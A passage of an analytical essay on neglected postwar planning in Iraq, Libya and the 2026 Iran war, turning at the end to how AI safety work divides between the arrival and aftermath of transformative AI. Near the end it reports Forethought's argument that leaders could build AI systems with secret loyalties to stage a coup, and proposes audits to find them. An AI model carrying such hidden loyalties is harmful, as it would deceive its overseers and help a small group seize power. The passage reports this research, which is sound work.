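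Other facts don't fit Rapport's theory well. Rumsfeld thought the generals wanted far too many troops for the invasion itself, which seems optimistic about combat, though he turned out to be right. Blair named civil strife as the biggest risk when the theory predicts he would have been focused on the benefits of success. The clearest problem is what happened in April 2003, when Baghdad's ministries were burning and the aftermath was no longer distant in any sense. If distance had caused the neglect, Rumsfeld and Franks should have begun to think about feasibility then. Instead they stopped the reinforcements and kept to a timetable for withdrawal.

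In *Waging War, Planning Peace*, Rapport (2015) compares Iraq with three earlier cases (Germany in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam) to see whether presidents with other advisers and other enemies reasoned about non-combat operations in the same way. James McAllister, a historian of American policy towards Germany, found the argument persuasive in all four cases, but he wrote this in an endorsement chosen by the publisher.

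Germany is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Allied staffs began planning the occupation two years before the surrender, when it was further off than Phase IV ever was for Franks. The theory can allow for this if it applies only to leaders, who were thinking about victory, and not to staffs whose next job was the occupation. But then a government can overcome the bias by assigning the aftermath to people with no other duties, and the explanation again depends on who was responsible for the aftermath.

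### The failed replication

Psychologists have lost much of their confidence in the theory. Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, invited laboratories to jointly repeat some of its main experiments. The call noted signs that journals had published successes and left out failures, and that half the earlier studies had 48 participants or fewer. *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post presenting a statistical reanalysis of the published results, concluded that they offered no credible evidence for the effect and predicted that the new project would not find much.

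*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reported the results in April 2026, from almost 11,800 participants in 27 countries and regions. According to CLIMR, the project's own description, the test of distance in time closely repeated a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope. Participants in that kind of experiment choose between two descriptions of an everyday action, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. The theory predicts that people will more often choose the description that gives the purpose when the action is further away.

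The researchers measured the effect as a difference between groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 is usually considered large and 0.2 small.

| Kind of distance | Original effect | Effect in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social distance | No single original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
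| Likelihood | No single original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The effect of time remained, but at less than a tenth of its original size. Social distance appeared to have the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the questionnaire, where the more abstract answers also tended to differ in how positive they sounded. Defenders of the theory replied that many participants had not been paying attention, and that other large studies, registered in advance, had found the effect.

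The pattern Rapport found in Bush's and Rumsfeld's assessments in 2002 can be real even if he has the wrong cause. The replication also tested how people describe everyday actions, not whether they neglect feasibility when they make decisions about distant events, which is the part of the theory Rapport needs. But he presented the theory as established and as explaining an otherwise puzzling pattern, and an effect of 0.08 is weak support for an explanation of a mistake this large.

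### Which explanations apply beyond Iraq

The diplomatic explanation is the most specific to Iraq. It applies only when somebody chooses to bring about an event while still denying that they have decided to. A government preparing for a flood has no reason to hide its plans for the aftermath. The argument about honest estimates applies more widely, to any undertaking whose sponsors need permission or money and would find both harder to get if they admitted the full cost. It explains little when the event will happen whatever anyone estimates.

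Ownership can be divided wherever one organisation causes an event and others have to deal with the results. Britain had the same gap without the quarrels peculiar to the Bush administration. Untested assumptions are a danger in every plan, but especially in plans for the aftermath of a decisive event, because only the event can test them. Franks's commanders could watch the Iraqi army and adjust Phase III as they went, but they could not find out whether the police would stay at their posts until the regime had fallen, and by then any replacements should already have been in Baghdad.

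Construal level theory would apply most widely, because it requires only a sequence of steps with the goal at the end, not rival departments or anyone to persuade. It also has the weakest evidence. But even if distance has almost no effect on how people think, divided responsibility and assumptions that nobody can test in time are enough to make an aftermath easy to neglect.

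## Whether better planning would have changed the outcome

By 2005 many supporters of the invasion had decided that the war was a good idea but that Bush's administration had carried it out badly. The journalist George Packer, one of them, described the bad execution at length in *The Assassins' Gate*. Some opponents of the war, including Fallows, gave a similar account. On this view, more troops, an intact Iraqi army and an early plan for the aftermath would have prevented the worst. Bensahel also argues that the planning mistakes together caused victory on the battlefield to be followed by an insurgency.

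Sam Rosenfeld and Matthew Yglesias rejected the idea that better planning would have changed the outcome in The American Prospect's *Incompetence Dodge* (2005). They argued that turning Iraq into a liberal democracy by force was an unachievable aim, and that blaming Bush's team let the war's supporters avoid asking why they had backed it. Jonathan Chait, one of those supporters, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *A liberal hawk strikes back*. He admitted that people like him thought it "mostly absolves us" that a Republican administration had conducted the war. Rosenfeld and Yglesias, for their part, wanted to save the idea of humanitarian intervention from its association with Iraq.

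*The Assassin's Gate*, Crooked Timber's review of Packer's book, points out that four hundred pages on how badly the occupation went do not prove that a competent one would have worked. But even if no occupier could have made Iraq a liberal democracy, a competent one might still have left it much less violent.

### The limits of a larger force

Rosenfeld and Yglesias began with troop numbers. Matching Kosovo's ratio of soldiers to people would have taken about 500,000 troops in Iraq. Because units have to rotate, an army needs two soldiers for each one it keeps in the field, so this force would have required a million, the size of the entire US Army, including the National Guard and the reserves. An Army staff officer told Packer that 350,000 to 400,000 troops "could have been mustered" on extended rotations, though with difficulty. In their reply to Packer, *Learning Right Lessons* (The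 American Prospect, 2005), Rosenfeld and Yglesias calculated that even that force would have tied up about 70 per cent of the Army.

Rosenfeld and Yglesias's arithmetic rules out a lasting force on Kosovo's scale, although it omits the marines and America's allies, but it is much less relevant to the first few months. Chait had suggested that a very large force could have restored order quickly and then shrunk. Rosenfeld and Yglesias answered that past operations had allowed such reductions only after several years, and that it would be irresponsible to start a war of choice on a hunch that order would come sooner. But half a million soldiers were not needed in April 2003. Rumsfeld had another 50,000 combat troops on their way and cancelled them. Task Force IV's minimum of about 200,000 would have taken some 40 per cent of the Army by the same calculation, which is a heavy but possible burden.

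Rosenfeld and Yglesias are more convincing about Iraqi politics. They accept that dissolving the army and purging the Ba'athists alienated Sunnis, but say that the Shi'a and Kurdish communities "virtually demanded" both. The Americans later tried to conciliate the Sunnis. In June 2004 they helped install Iyad Allawi, a secular Shi'a and former Ba'athist, as prime minister, and he tried to curtail the purge and bring old-regime officials into the security services. The results were disappointing, and Iraqis voted overwhelmingly against him in the next election. Allawi's experience is a weak test of what conciliation could have done in the spring of 2003, because the insurgents had been fighting for a year by the time he took office.

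Rosenfeld and Yglesias mainly argue that outside armies can separate fighting groups but cannot make them agree on how to share a country. *Ending Civil Wars*, a study they cite, found that three things most often make peace hard to secure: factions willing to wreck an agreement by violence, hostile neighbours, and valuable goods that are easy to sell. Iraq had all three and no agreement to begin with. Rosenfeld and Yglesias think that if the Americans had kept the Sunnis content, they might have provoked the Kurds to secede or Shi'a militias to revolt. They claim only that the war lacked reasonable prospects of success, not that failure was inevitable. In The American Prospect's *Beyond Recriminations* (2006), Rosenfeld added that he did not think the project was impossible under all circumstances.

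### Downes's 120 regime changes

Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, extended the argument about Iraq to regime change in general. The title of his book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) is the same phrase Franks used in his warning, but Downes uses it more broadly, to mean that overthrowing a government is often easy and usually goes wrong afterwards. According to a review by Ray, Downes collected 120 cases between 1816 and 2008 in which one state imposed regime change on another. He sorted them into those that replaced only the leader, those that also built new institutions, and those that restored an earlier regime.

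Downes found that regime change made civil war and the violent or irregular removal of the new leader more likely, and did not reduce conflict between the intervening state and its target. In the book, about a third of the cases led to civil war within ten years. In an earlier essay, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), he put the share above 40 per cent. Both figures are alarming, but they also mean that most imposed regime changes did not lead to civil war in that time.

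He gives two reasons for the pattern, which Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) sets out in a favourable review:

- **Military disintegration:** when an invader breaks up the defeated army, soldiers scatter with their skills and often their weapons, and some become the core of an insurgency. Downes stresses that this had happened in Iraq before Bremer dissolved the army.
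- **Competing principals:** a leader whom foreigners install must satisfy both them and his own people. If he pleases one side he angers the other, and either can bring him down.

One objection is that regime change may not cause the civil wars that follow it, because governments do not pick their targets at random. Downes and Jonathan Monten note in the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow, and such states are prone to civil war anyway.

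To deal with this, Downes estimated each country's yearly risk of civil war while controlling for other known causes. He also used matching to compare each country that had a regime change with similar countries that did not, and he compared successful regime changes with failed attempts, where an intervener had chosen the target but the regime survived. He still concluded that regime change itself raises the risk. These methods can remove the effect of measured differences, such as income or ethnic diversity. They help less if interveners attack when they sense that a ruler is losing control, since no dataset going back to 1816 records that well.

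Another study by Downes and Monten, on whether 107 regime changes led to democracy, shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, reports that when interveners tried to build democratic institutions, the link with later democracy was strong across all 6,618 cases in the data, but only weakly significant once the researchers compared similar cases. Some of the apparent success of democracy-building may therefore have come from working in countries where democracy was already more likely. Peceny also objects that the data leave out peace settlements such as Bosnia's, where foreign intervention sometimes went better.

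Ray thinks Downes's book should not have controlled for intervening variables, meaning things that regime change alters and that then affect the outcome. If an invasion ruins an economy and the ruin helps cause a war, controlling for the economy hides part of the invasion's effect. That mistake would usually make regime change look less dangerous than it is, so correcting it might strengthen Downes's conclusion.

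Downes found that replacing only the leader carried the most risk. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2010) found instead that regime change rarely caused a civil war unless it came with a war between states and a change of institutions. Iraq had both. The paper's explanation is that war and new institutions damage a state's ability to govern its territory. Planners can reduce that kind of damage by guarding ministries and keeping civil servants at work.

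Downes draws a harsher conclusion, that the downsides of regime change "cannot be fully avoided by doing it better or smarter or with more resources". His statistics do not test this directly, because they compare countries with and without regime change but do not measure the quality of planning. He also says only that the downsides cannot be "fully" avoided, so someone who accepts every finding in the book can still believe that a better plan would have saved many lives in Iraq.

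### Edelstein's 24 occupations

In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), David Edelstein examined 24 military occupations since 1815 and judged each by whether it secured the occupier's long-term interests at a reasonable cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. One of the failures was Britain's occupation of Iraq, which began in 1918 and ended in 1932 when Britain withdrew in the face of widespread popular opposition.

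His explanation starts from a dilemma. An occupier needs years to rebuild a country, but the longer it stays, the more the population resents it and the more its own voters want to leave. Three conditions can buy time:

| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The population saw that it needed help to rebuild | 5 of 7 | 1 of 13 |
| Occupier and population faced a common external threat | 6 of 7 | 1 of 17 |
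| The occupier's promise to leave was credible | 4 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Edelstein rated the remaining cases as mixed on the need for help or the credibility of the promise. He thought Iraq failed on all three counts in 2004. Many Iraqis had never accepted that they needed an occupation, the worst threats came from inside the country, and few trusted the Americans to hand power to a truly independent government.

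The pattern is striking, but it rests on few independent cases. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War, when several of the conditions held at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Edelstein also concedes that his conditions are partly effects of success, since people are more likely to trust an occupier who is doing well. His 2008 book covers 26 cases, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, but that does little to resolve these problems.

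Some of his findings support the case for planning. He partly blames unclear goals and untrained staff for several failures, including the American occupation of Cuba that ended in 1902. The troops had to return in 1906. Ambitious occupations also did better than modest ones. Nine of the 17 that tried to remake a country's politics and economy had full or mixed success, compared with two of the seven that sought only security. This is some evidence against the view that the Americans failed in Iraq simply because they tried to do too much, though most of the difference comes from the successes of the 1940s.

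### Germany after 1945

People who blame poor execution often point to Germany, where Allied staffs had two years to plan the occupation. Edelstein describes Civil Affairs Training Schools at several American universities, including Virginia and Yale, which taught future administrators the language, history and culture of the countries they would govern. He puts the force in western Germany at 400,000. ORHA, by comparison, had fewer than 170 people when it flew to Kuwait, and hardly any of them knew Arabic.

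But Germany also met all three of Edelstein's conditions. The war had destroyed the old regime and much of the country, so Germans needed help to rebuild. They feared the Soviet Union as much as the Americans did. John McCloy, who ran the American occupation from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, "we could do no wrong", while people in the rest of the American zone tended to criticise. Both places had the same occupier and the same planning, so the difference is good evidence that the threat mattered. Germany also had an industrial economy and little ethnic division, both of which Downes and Monten associate with successful democracy-building.

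Germans and Japanese needed help partly because the Allies had bombed their cities. Rosenfeld and Yglesias point out that people would now condemn this bombing as barbaric. The quick and accurate campaign of 2003 spared Iraqis that suffering, but by Edelstein's reasoning it also left them with less reason to accept an occupation and left many Ba'athists in place.

South Korea is a useful comparison because the United States also occupied it in the same years. The Americans sent 25,000 troops with no clear goals and poorly qualified leaders, and Edelstein rates the result as mixed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because Korea differed in other ways too. The war had done it little damage, and its people had just escaped decades of Japanese rule and wanted independence.

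Good planning did not make the Allies' forecasts accurate, either. American leaders expected to leave Japan within two or three years but stayed almost seven, and in Germany they eventually abandoned their programme for removing Nazis from public life. They had enough trained people and troops to cope when their forecasts were wrong. Iraq's planners could not have recreated the Soviet threat, so this capacity is probably the most useful thing they could have copied from Germany.

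### Mosul under the 101st Airborne

A comparison within Iraq holds more conditions constant. In late April 2003, after Mosul's police and soldiers had fled, Petraeus arrived with most of the 101st Airborne Division, nearly 20,000 troops. Mosul was hard to govern, with a Sunni Arab majority, a large Kurdish minority and many former army officers.

Within about two weeks, Petraeus had arranged for local delegates to choose a provincial council and a governor. His soldiers patrolled on foot, recruited police, reopened trade with Syria and paid for thousands of small projects, largely with money seized from the old regime. They also softened the purge of Ba'athists. Riots over army pay broke out in June, but for several months Mosul was calmer than Baghdad or Fallujah.

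In early 2004 a force less than half the size replaced the division. Insurgents killed the province's governor that July. In November, while American troops were fighting in Fallujah, insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, and most of the police deserted.

Mosul suggests that enough soldiers, ready money and a commander who wanted to govern could keep order for a time, even among people with strong reasons to resent the occupation. It is weaker evidence about planning before the war, because Petraeus was improvising without a detailed Phase IV plan. The smaller force was only one cause of the collapse. Attacks in the city had increased in late 2003, before the division left, money for projects had begun to run out, and insurgents were growing stronger across the country. Still, the police Petraeus had recruited could not hold the city without a large American force behind them,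 so his success had not yet produced the political settlement that Rosenfeld and Yglesias thought outsiders could not supply.

### Preventing the insurgency or limiting the harm

The claim that better planning would have prevented the insurgency altogether has little support. The invasion took power from Sunni Arabs who had held it for generations, and they would have known this under any plan. Foreign fighters could cross long borders that even a much larger force would have struggled to close. Downes's and Edelstein's findings both suggest that Iraq was a poor candidate for a peaceful occupation, though neither rules one out. Even in Mosul, where the occupation was among the best run in the country, attacks were increasing within months.

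It is much more likely that planning would have reduced the harm. Small guard units like the one at the Oil Ministry could have protected other ministries and some of the munitions depots, and paying former soldiers promptly would have prevented at least some of the riots. These measures depended more on decisions and a list of priorities than on transforming Iraq. They would also have helped, whichever theory of the insurgency is right, because a government with offices, files and electricity can deal better with any enemy.

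Nobody can say how much harm better planning would have prevented. Rosenfeld and Yglesias could argue that a calmer 2003 would only have postponed the fight over who ruled Iraq, and events in Mosul lend that argument some support. But even a delay would have been valuable if it had given Iraqis time to train a police force and negotiate a constitution before the bombings began.

### Whether an honest plan would have stopped the invasion

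If the aim was out of reach, planners could have helped most by finding this out before March 2003. An honest plan would have included a number of troops, a cost and a range of outcomes, and after seeing these Bush might have decided that the war was not worth it. This possibility has the largest stakes, since not invading would have prevented all the deaths that followed from the invasion, though Iraqis would have remained under Saddam.

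Downes suspects that interveners often have poor information about their targets and are too preoccupied with toppling a government to think about what follows. If so, better planning could change their minds. But The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011) reports that the political scientist James Fearon questioned whether American leaders typically fail to realise that regime change can lead to civil war.

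Bush's and Blair's behaviour fits Fearon's view better. Both had heard warnings about the aftermath and went ahead. Neither saw a full and honest estimate, so one might still have changed their minds, but they showed little sign of looking for a reason to stop.

Congress might have been easier to persuade. Rosenfeld and Yglesias say that people at the time took Shinseki's estimate as a warning against the war itself. But he gave it in February 2003, after Congress had authorised the use of force the previous October. To affect that vote, someone would have had to produce the estimate in the summer of 2002. Even then, it would have had to change many senators' minds, because the Senate approved the war by 77 to 23.

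## Reforms after Iraq and the wars that tested them, 2004 to 2026

In July 2004, weeks after the CPA dissolved, Colin Powell opened an office in the State Department to prepare for the next similar operation. Two directives and two acts of Congress followed by 2019, most of them meant to make somebody responsible for a war's aftermath, with staff and money ready in advance. President Donald Trump's administration dismantled most of what these measures had set up in 2025, and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

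### Powell's office and the two directives

Congress gave the new Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization (S/CRS) six tasks, including planning the civilian response to foreign crises and training people to carry it out. Senators Richard Lugar and Joseph Biden had proposed a stronger office with its own emergency fund, but the full Senate never voted on their bill, so Powell set up S/CRS without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*, a history written for Congress in 2012, reports that S/CRS had 37 staff at the start of 2005 and never quite reached 200. The office had no separate budget line until 2008.

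In December 2005 Bush signed NSPD-44, which put the secretary of state in charge of planning the civilian side of such operations. This reversed his January 2003 decision to give the Pentagon responsibility for postwar Iraq. In 2007 the NSC's deputies approved rules under which S/CRS would also support a group of civilian planners inside the military headquarters. CENTCOM had no such group in 2002. But the State Department's regional bureaus, which traditionally led the response to conflicts, resisted S/CRS. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service wrote that NSPD-44 was still formally in force but "may not be observed in practice".

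The Pentagon's reform was more radical on paper. Directive 3000.05 of November 2005 made stability operations a "core U.S. military mission" with a "priority comparable to combat operations". It required soldiers to do the work if civilians could not. The answer CENTCOM's officers gave about security at Garner's February 2003 meeting would now have been against policy.

The directive was an internal order, so it brought no money or troops. The Army rewrote its doctrine and its engineers prepared units for reconstruction, but Stuart Bowen, the head of SIGIR, told a congressional commission in February 2009 that progress had been "uneven". In January 2012 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer size its forces for large, prolonged stability operations. A 2018 version of the directive gave the military mainly a supporting role, behind the State Department and USAID. *U.S. Foreign Assistance*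 (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) describes how the Trump administration dismissed nearly all of USAID's 10,000 staff in 2025, leaving little more than a legal shell.

### The civilian corps

A version of the Lugar-Biden bill finally became law in October 2008 as the Reconstruction and Stabilization Civilian Management Act. It made S/CRS permanent, so no administration could abolish it without Congress's consent. It also authorised a corps of civilians for work such as police training, public administration and rebuilding courts. The act did not specify the size of the corps, but the Bush administration planned for 4,250 people.

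| Part of the corps | Who would serve | Time to deploy | Planned | January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Full-time government staff | 48 hours | 250 | 131 |
| Standby | Government staff with other jobs | 30 days | 2,000 | 590 |
| Reserve | Outside experts | 45 to 60 days | 2,000 | 0 |

The active part therefore had fewer people than ORHA took to Kuwait in March 2003. The standby part had nearly halved in a year.

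Money was the most obvious problem. Bowen told the commission that if Congress expected the act to succeed, "it should consider funding the initiative". The Obama administration asked for $323 million for 2010. Congress provided $150 million, took back $70 million of it, and refused the only request ever made for the reserve. *The New Rules*, a World Politics Review column on SIGIR's history of the reconstruction, had called the history's optimism about the reforms "truly unwarranted", and the budgets supported that judgment.

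Some members of Congress thought the corps was growing too fast to be effective. There was also a case against having one at all. In a 2006 study, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the strategy behind S/CRS would lead the United States into fruitless interventions. That fear is reasonable, because a government that believes it can manage the aftermath of a war has one less reason to avoid fighting it. But Bush invaded Iraq without such a corps, so the lack of one is not much of a restraint.

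SIGIR wanted to go further and replace the scattered offices with a single one under the NSC, so that someone would be accountable if planning failed. Petraeus had told Bowen that the State Department would never put an ambassador under a general, and that the Pentagon would never put a general under an ambassador. Ten years after the invasion, creating a joint civilian and military office was still first on SIGIR's list of lessons (Cizza, 2013, *Lessons from Iraq*).

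Instead, the Obama administration absorbed S/CRS into a new Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations in November 2011, and the Trump administration disbanded the bureau in 2025. The coordinator's post still exists because the 2008 act requires it, and Mongan writes in *The End of CSO* that it appears to have moved to the refugee bureau. Mongan, who worked for S/CRS and its successor from 2005, calls the disbanded bureau the only part of the department whose specific job was to think such missions through.

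Mongan defends his old employer, but he does not claim that it had won the argument. The State Department never liked sending diplomats into danger, he writes, and policymakers stopped supporting such missions after the 2012 attack on the American compound in Benghazi, Libya. When the department's security service planned a mission in one African country, it concluded that the mission would need 50 guards, which left room for four people to do the diplomatic work, and nobody then asked what those four could achieve.

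### The Global Fragility Act

Trump signed the Global Fragility Act in December 2019. Its sponsors drew on the experience of Iraq and Afghanistan, but the act dealt with preventing and containing wars in weak states and would not have supplied an occupation plan. It required American diplomats, aid officials and soldiers to work from one plan in at least five fragile countries for ten years. The State Department would lead, and according to Devex's *Global Fragility Act passes as part of US budget deal*, the secretary of state had to approve any Pentagon involvement. The act authorised at least $230 million a year for five years, according to Mercy Corps' *GFA Summary and Timeline* (2020).

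The government was slow to use the act. President Biden did not name the places until April 2022, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Global Fragility Act*. They were Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea and a group of five coastal West African states. Howell (2026), in *Global Fragility Reauthorization Act*, counts only two years of joint programmes. Two former officials who helped to run them report in Just Security's *Global Fragility Act 2.0?* that surveys in West African border areas found more trust in the security forces and less support for extremists. These findings are encouraging, but the officials were assessing their own work over a short period. Mongan makes the serious criticism that the act's planners set goals for each country without consulting the people who planned staffing and security there.

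In 2025 the administration cancelled more than $200 million of funding related to the Global Fragility Act, and by that autumn work under the act had "effectively ground to a halt", according to Just Security. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code authorises money for the act's main fund only up to fiscal year 2024. Senators of both parties introduced a bill to renew the act in August 2025, but campaigners were still calling for renewal in June 2026, including Alexander (2026) in *Reauthorizing the Global Fragility Act To Save More Lives*.

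Congress had also provided money for this work in 2025, and it would expire if the State Department did not commit it by the end of September 2026. In the last week of that month, the department rushed out $4 billion of expiring aid of all kinds. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Restoring Congressional Power to Enable Effective U.S. Foreign Assistance* (2026) says it is unclear where the money went, so it is hard to tell whether the fragile states got their share.

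### Libya in 2011

When NATO began bombing Libya in March 2011, S/CRS was nearly seven years old and Biden, who had co-written the bill behind the 2008 act, was vice president. The UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians from the troops of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969. The campaign turned into an effort to remove him, and rebels killed him that October. NATO sent no occupation force. On 6 January 2012, S/CRS and the civilian corps had 51 people working abroad, including 30 in Afghanistan and one in Libya.

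The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reported on Britain's part in the Libyan war in September 2016, two months after the Chilcot report. It found that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change without a strategy for supporting Libya after Gaddafi. It said the results included fighting between militias, economic collapse, the spread of Gaddafi's weapons across the region and the growth of Islamic State in North Africa. It held David Cameron, prime minister during the war, ultimately responsible.

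President Barack Obama reached a similar judgement. In April 2016 he said his worst mistake in office was probably "failing to plan for the day after" in Libya, although he still thought intervening had been right. He had also told *The Atlantic* that Europe's closeness to Libya had led him to put too much faith in the Europeans to follow up. As in Iraq, each party had relied on another to deal with the aftermath.

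Libya's new leaders did not want foreign troops, and without troops a few hundred civilians probably could not have disarmed the militias. So even a full corps might not have saved the country. But the case does show that knowing about Iraq was not enough. Obama had opposed that war, partly because of what an occupation would involve, yet his government hardly used its office for this kind of work in Libya. Eleven years later, Libya was on Biden's list of fragile countries. The Senate's renewal bill would end the act's work there, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2678 (119th) Bill Overview*.

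### The aims of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump told Iranians that day, "When we are finished, take over your government". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the attack would "create the conditions" for them to decide their own future. Jackson (2026), in *An Unlearned Lesson*, quotes both statements and adds that the two governments had other aims, above all to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even so, they had left it to the Iranian public to overthrow the regime as well as replace it.

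By the second week, senior officials were describing narrower aims for the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that regime change "is not the objective", and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth rejected nation-building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Should Defang Iran's Government, Not Destroy It*. Hegseth also said that this was not a regime change war but that the regime had changed, a remark that puzzled the analysts in CSIS's *Would Regime Change Solve the Iran Challenge?*. The Washington Institute's *An Achievable Goal in Iran* called the administration's ambitions "vague and inconsistent".

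The two aims need different plans because they lead to different aftermaths. If the regime falls, somebody has to police the cities and secure the weapons. If it survives with its missiles and nuclear sites damaged, somebody has to stop it from rebuilding them, by agreement or by further attacks.

### What is known of the planning

Several analysts concluded that neither government had a plan for installing new rulers in Tehran after killing the old ones. *Regime Change in Iran, Underpants Gnomes, and the Phase II Problem* (Prieur, 2026) compared the strategy to a joke from the cartoon *South Park*, in which gnomes have a three-step plan that starts with stealing underpants and ends with making a profit, but has no second step.

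Kirkwood (2026), in *WSJ*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, warned Trump that a major attack would not bring down the regime. Raw Story's *Senior official makes astonishing claim on 'doomed' war* (2026) quotes an interview in which an unnamed senior official said that "we went in with no real mission".

This evidence is much thinner than the record on Iraq, which took years of declassification and official inquiries to assemble. Gabbard's warning also differs from those before the Iraq war, because she doubted that the regime would fall at all. There may be a plan for governing Iran that no outsider has seen. But the administration had closed the State Department's planning bureau the year before and was publicly disowning the work that such a plan would involve, so a serious plan is unlikely to have been guiding decisions.

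### After the bombing

Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran*, published in the US Army War College's War Room, counts this among the most effective attacks on a country's leadership in history, yet the regime survived. After a months-long ceasefire, the two sides signed an agreement in June. Turse (2026) argues in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that Trump had by then returned to the prewar position, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal.

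The June agreement allowed 60 days to end the war permanently and settle the nuclear question, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). About three weeks after the signing, the two sides were exchanging fire again. AFP's *Trumps says agreed to more Iran talks but insists truce over* (2026) reported that Trump had declared the truce over but agreed to more talks. The Jerusalem Post's *US reconsiders Iran regime change as Donald Trump loses faith in diplomacy* described overthrowing the government as an option again. The deadline passed in August. In early November the two governments were negotiating quietly, and Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

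The neglect probably recurred in Iran, but in a different form than in Iraq. The regime did not fall, so nobody needed the missing occupation plan. But the nuclear aim still depended on what came after the bombing, and deciding against an occupation did not settle how to turn damaged nuclear sites into a lasting limit on Iran's programme. More than eight months after the war began, the two governments had still not settled this.

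### Leaving the aftermath to others

Keeping ground troops out of Libya and Iran was a lesson from Iraq, and there is a good case for it. Thousands of Americans died in the occupation of Iraq, and the record of imposed regime change suggests that even a well-run occupation might have failed. S/CRS and the civilian corps came from a different lesson, that the mistake was to occupy a country without preparing for it. Avoiding occupations was cheaper and more popular than preparing for them, and it made the preparation look unnecessary.

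But a country whose government has fallen needs police and electricity whether or not foreign soldiers are there. In Libya, that problem fell to Libyans and to the neighbouring countries that received the weapons. Iranians have so far avoided it because their state held together. CFR's *Trump's Iran Campaign Ignores the Lessons of the Iraq War* argued that a military success would more likely splinter the country along ethnic lines, with a civil war that no power in the region could control.

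Some policymakers may have been willing to accept that. Jackson thinks American and Israeli leaders were tempted by the belief that killing Iran's rulers would produce either a more moderate government or a collapse that left the country badly weakened. Anyone who counts such a collapse as a success would see planning for order in Iran as wasted effort. The people with the strongest reasons to plan for it are Iranians and their neighbours, who did not choose when the war would start.

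## How AI preparation divides between the arrival of transformative AI and its aftermath, up to 2026

American planners could separate Phase III from Phase IV because a war usually has a recognisable end to major combat. Transformative AI may arrive without a day like the fall of Baghdad. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the major AI companies, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at these companies in only four years. If progress continues at this pace, people may lose their jobs to AI, a problem of the aftermath, while engineers are still working on the arrival. The line between arrival and aftermath is rough, but most preparation falls fairly clearly on one side of it.

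### Which work belongs where

People working on the arrival want to build very powerful AI without losing control of it or letting criminals and hostile states misuse it. They work on alignment, test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, protect models from theft, and debate how fast development should go. People working on the aftermath assume that this work succeeds. They study how people would live if their labour earned nothing, how to stop a small group from using AI to take power, whether AI systems could deserve moral or legal protection, and what would become of parliaments and courts.

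Some work prepares for both the arrival of transformative AI and its aftermath. Several examples appear in *Our research*, the publication list of Forethought, a group that studies very fast AI progress. Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued in April 2025 that leaders could build AI systems secretly loyal to themselves and use them to stage a coup, which would no longer need human soldiers. They want AI companies to audit their systems for such loyalties. Looking for hidden aims is much the same work as alignment research, but this danger belongs to the aftermath, because the system would be doing exactly what the leader wanted.

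Model specs, the documents in which companies set out how their systems should behave, also matter for both the arrival and the aftermath. Companies treat them as provisional, but James Tillman of Forethought thinks that training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations could carry today's choices into far more powerful systems. Slowing development also matters for both, because it gives engineers more time for alignment and governments more time for everything else, provided they use it.

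### How many people

There is no sound count of the people on each side. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) comes closest, estimating that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its list of organisations came from web searches and an AI research tool, and its staff estimates came from the organisations' websites. Readers who worked at two of the organisations disagreed with the results. One put the technical staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18, not 10. Another thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence belonged in the count.

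Nearly all of the 600 work on the arrival of transformative AI. The 500 are harder to sort because the count does not separate people who write rules for testing models from people who study the aftermath. The 500 include about 50 people at the European AI Office and eight at Forethought.

In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on the danger that AI will concentrate power, and that even fewer do so full-time. The figure of 600 for the arrival is more than ten times as large, but this informal estimate covers only one part of the aftermath and only people the organisation knows of.

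Both figures also leave out people who would be useful but don't describe their work as AI safety. An economist who studies unemployment insurance may know more about income without jobs than anyone at an AI institute. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that many people in governments, the law and universities already try to keep power in check. A wider definition would count many more people as working on the aftermath, though most of them are not preparing for anything as large as transformative AI.

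### Who pays

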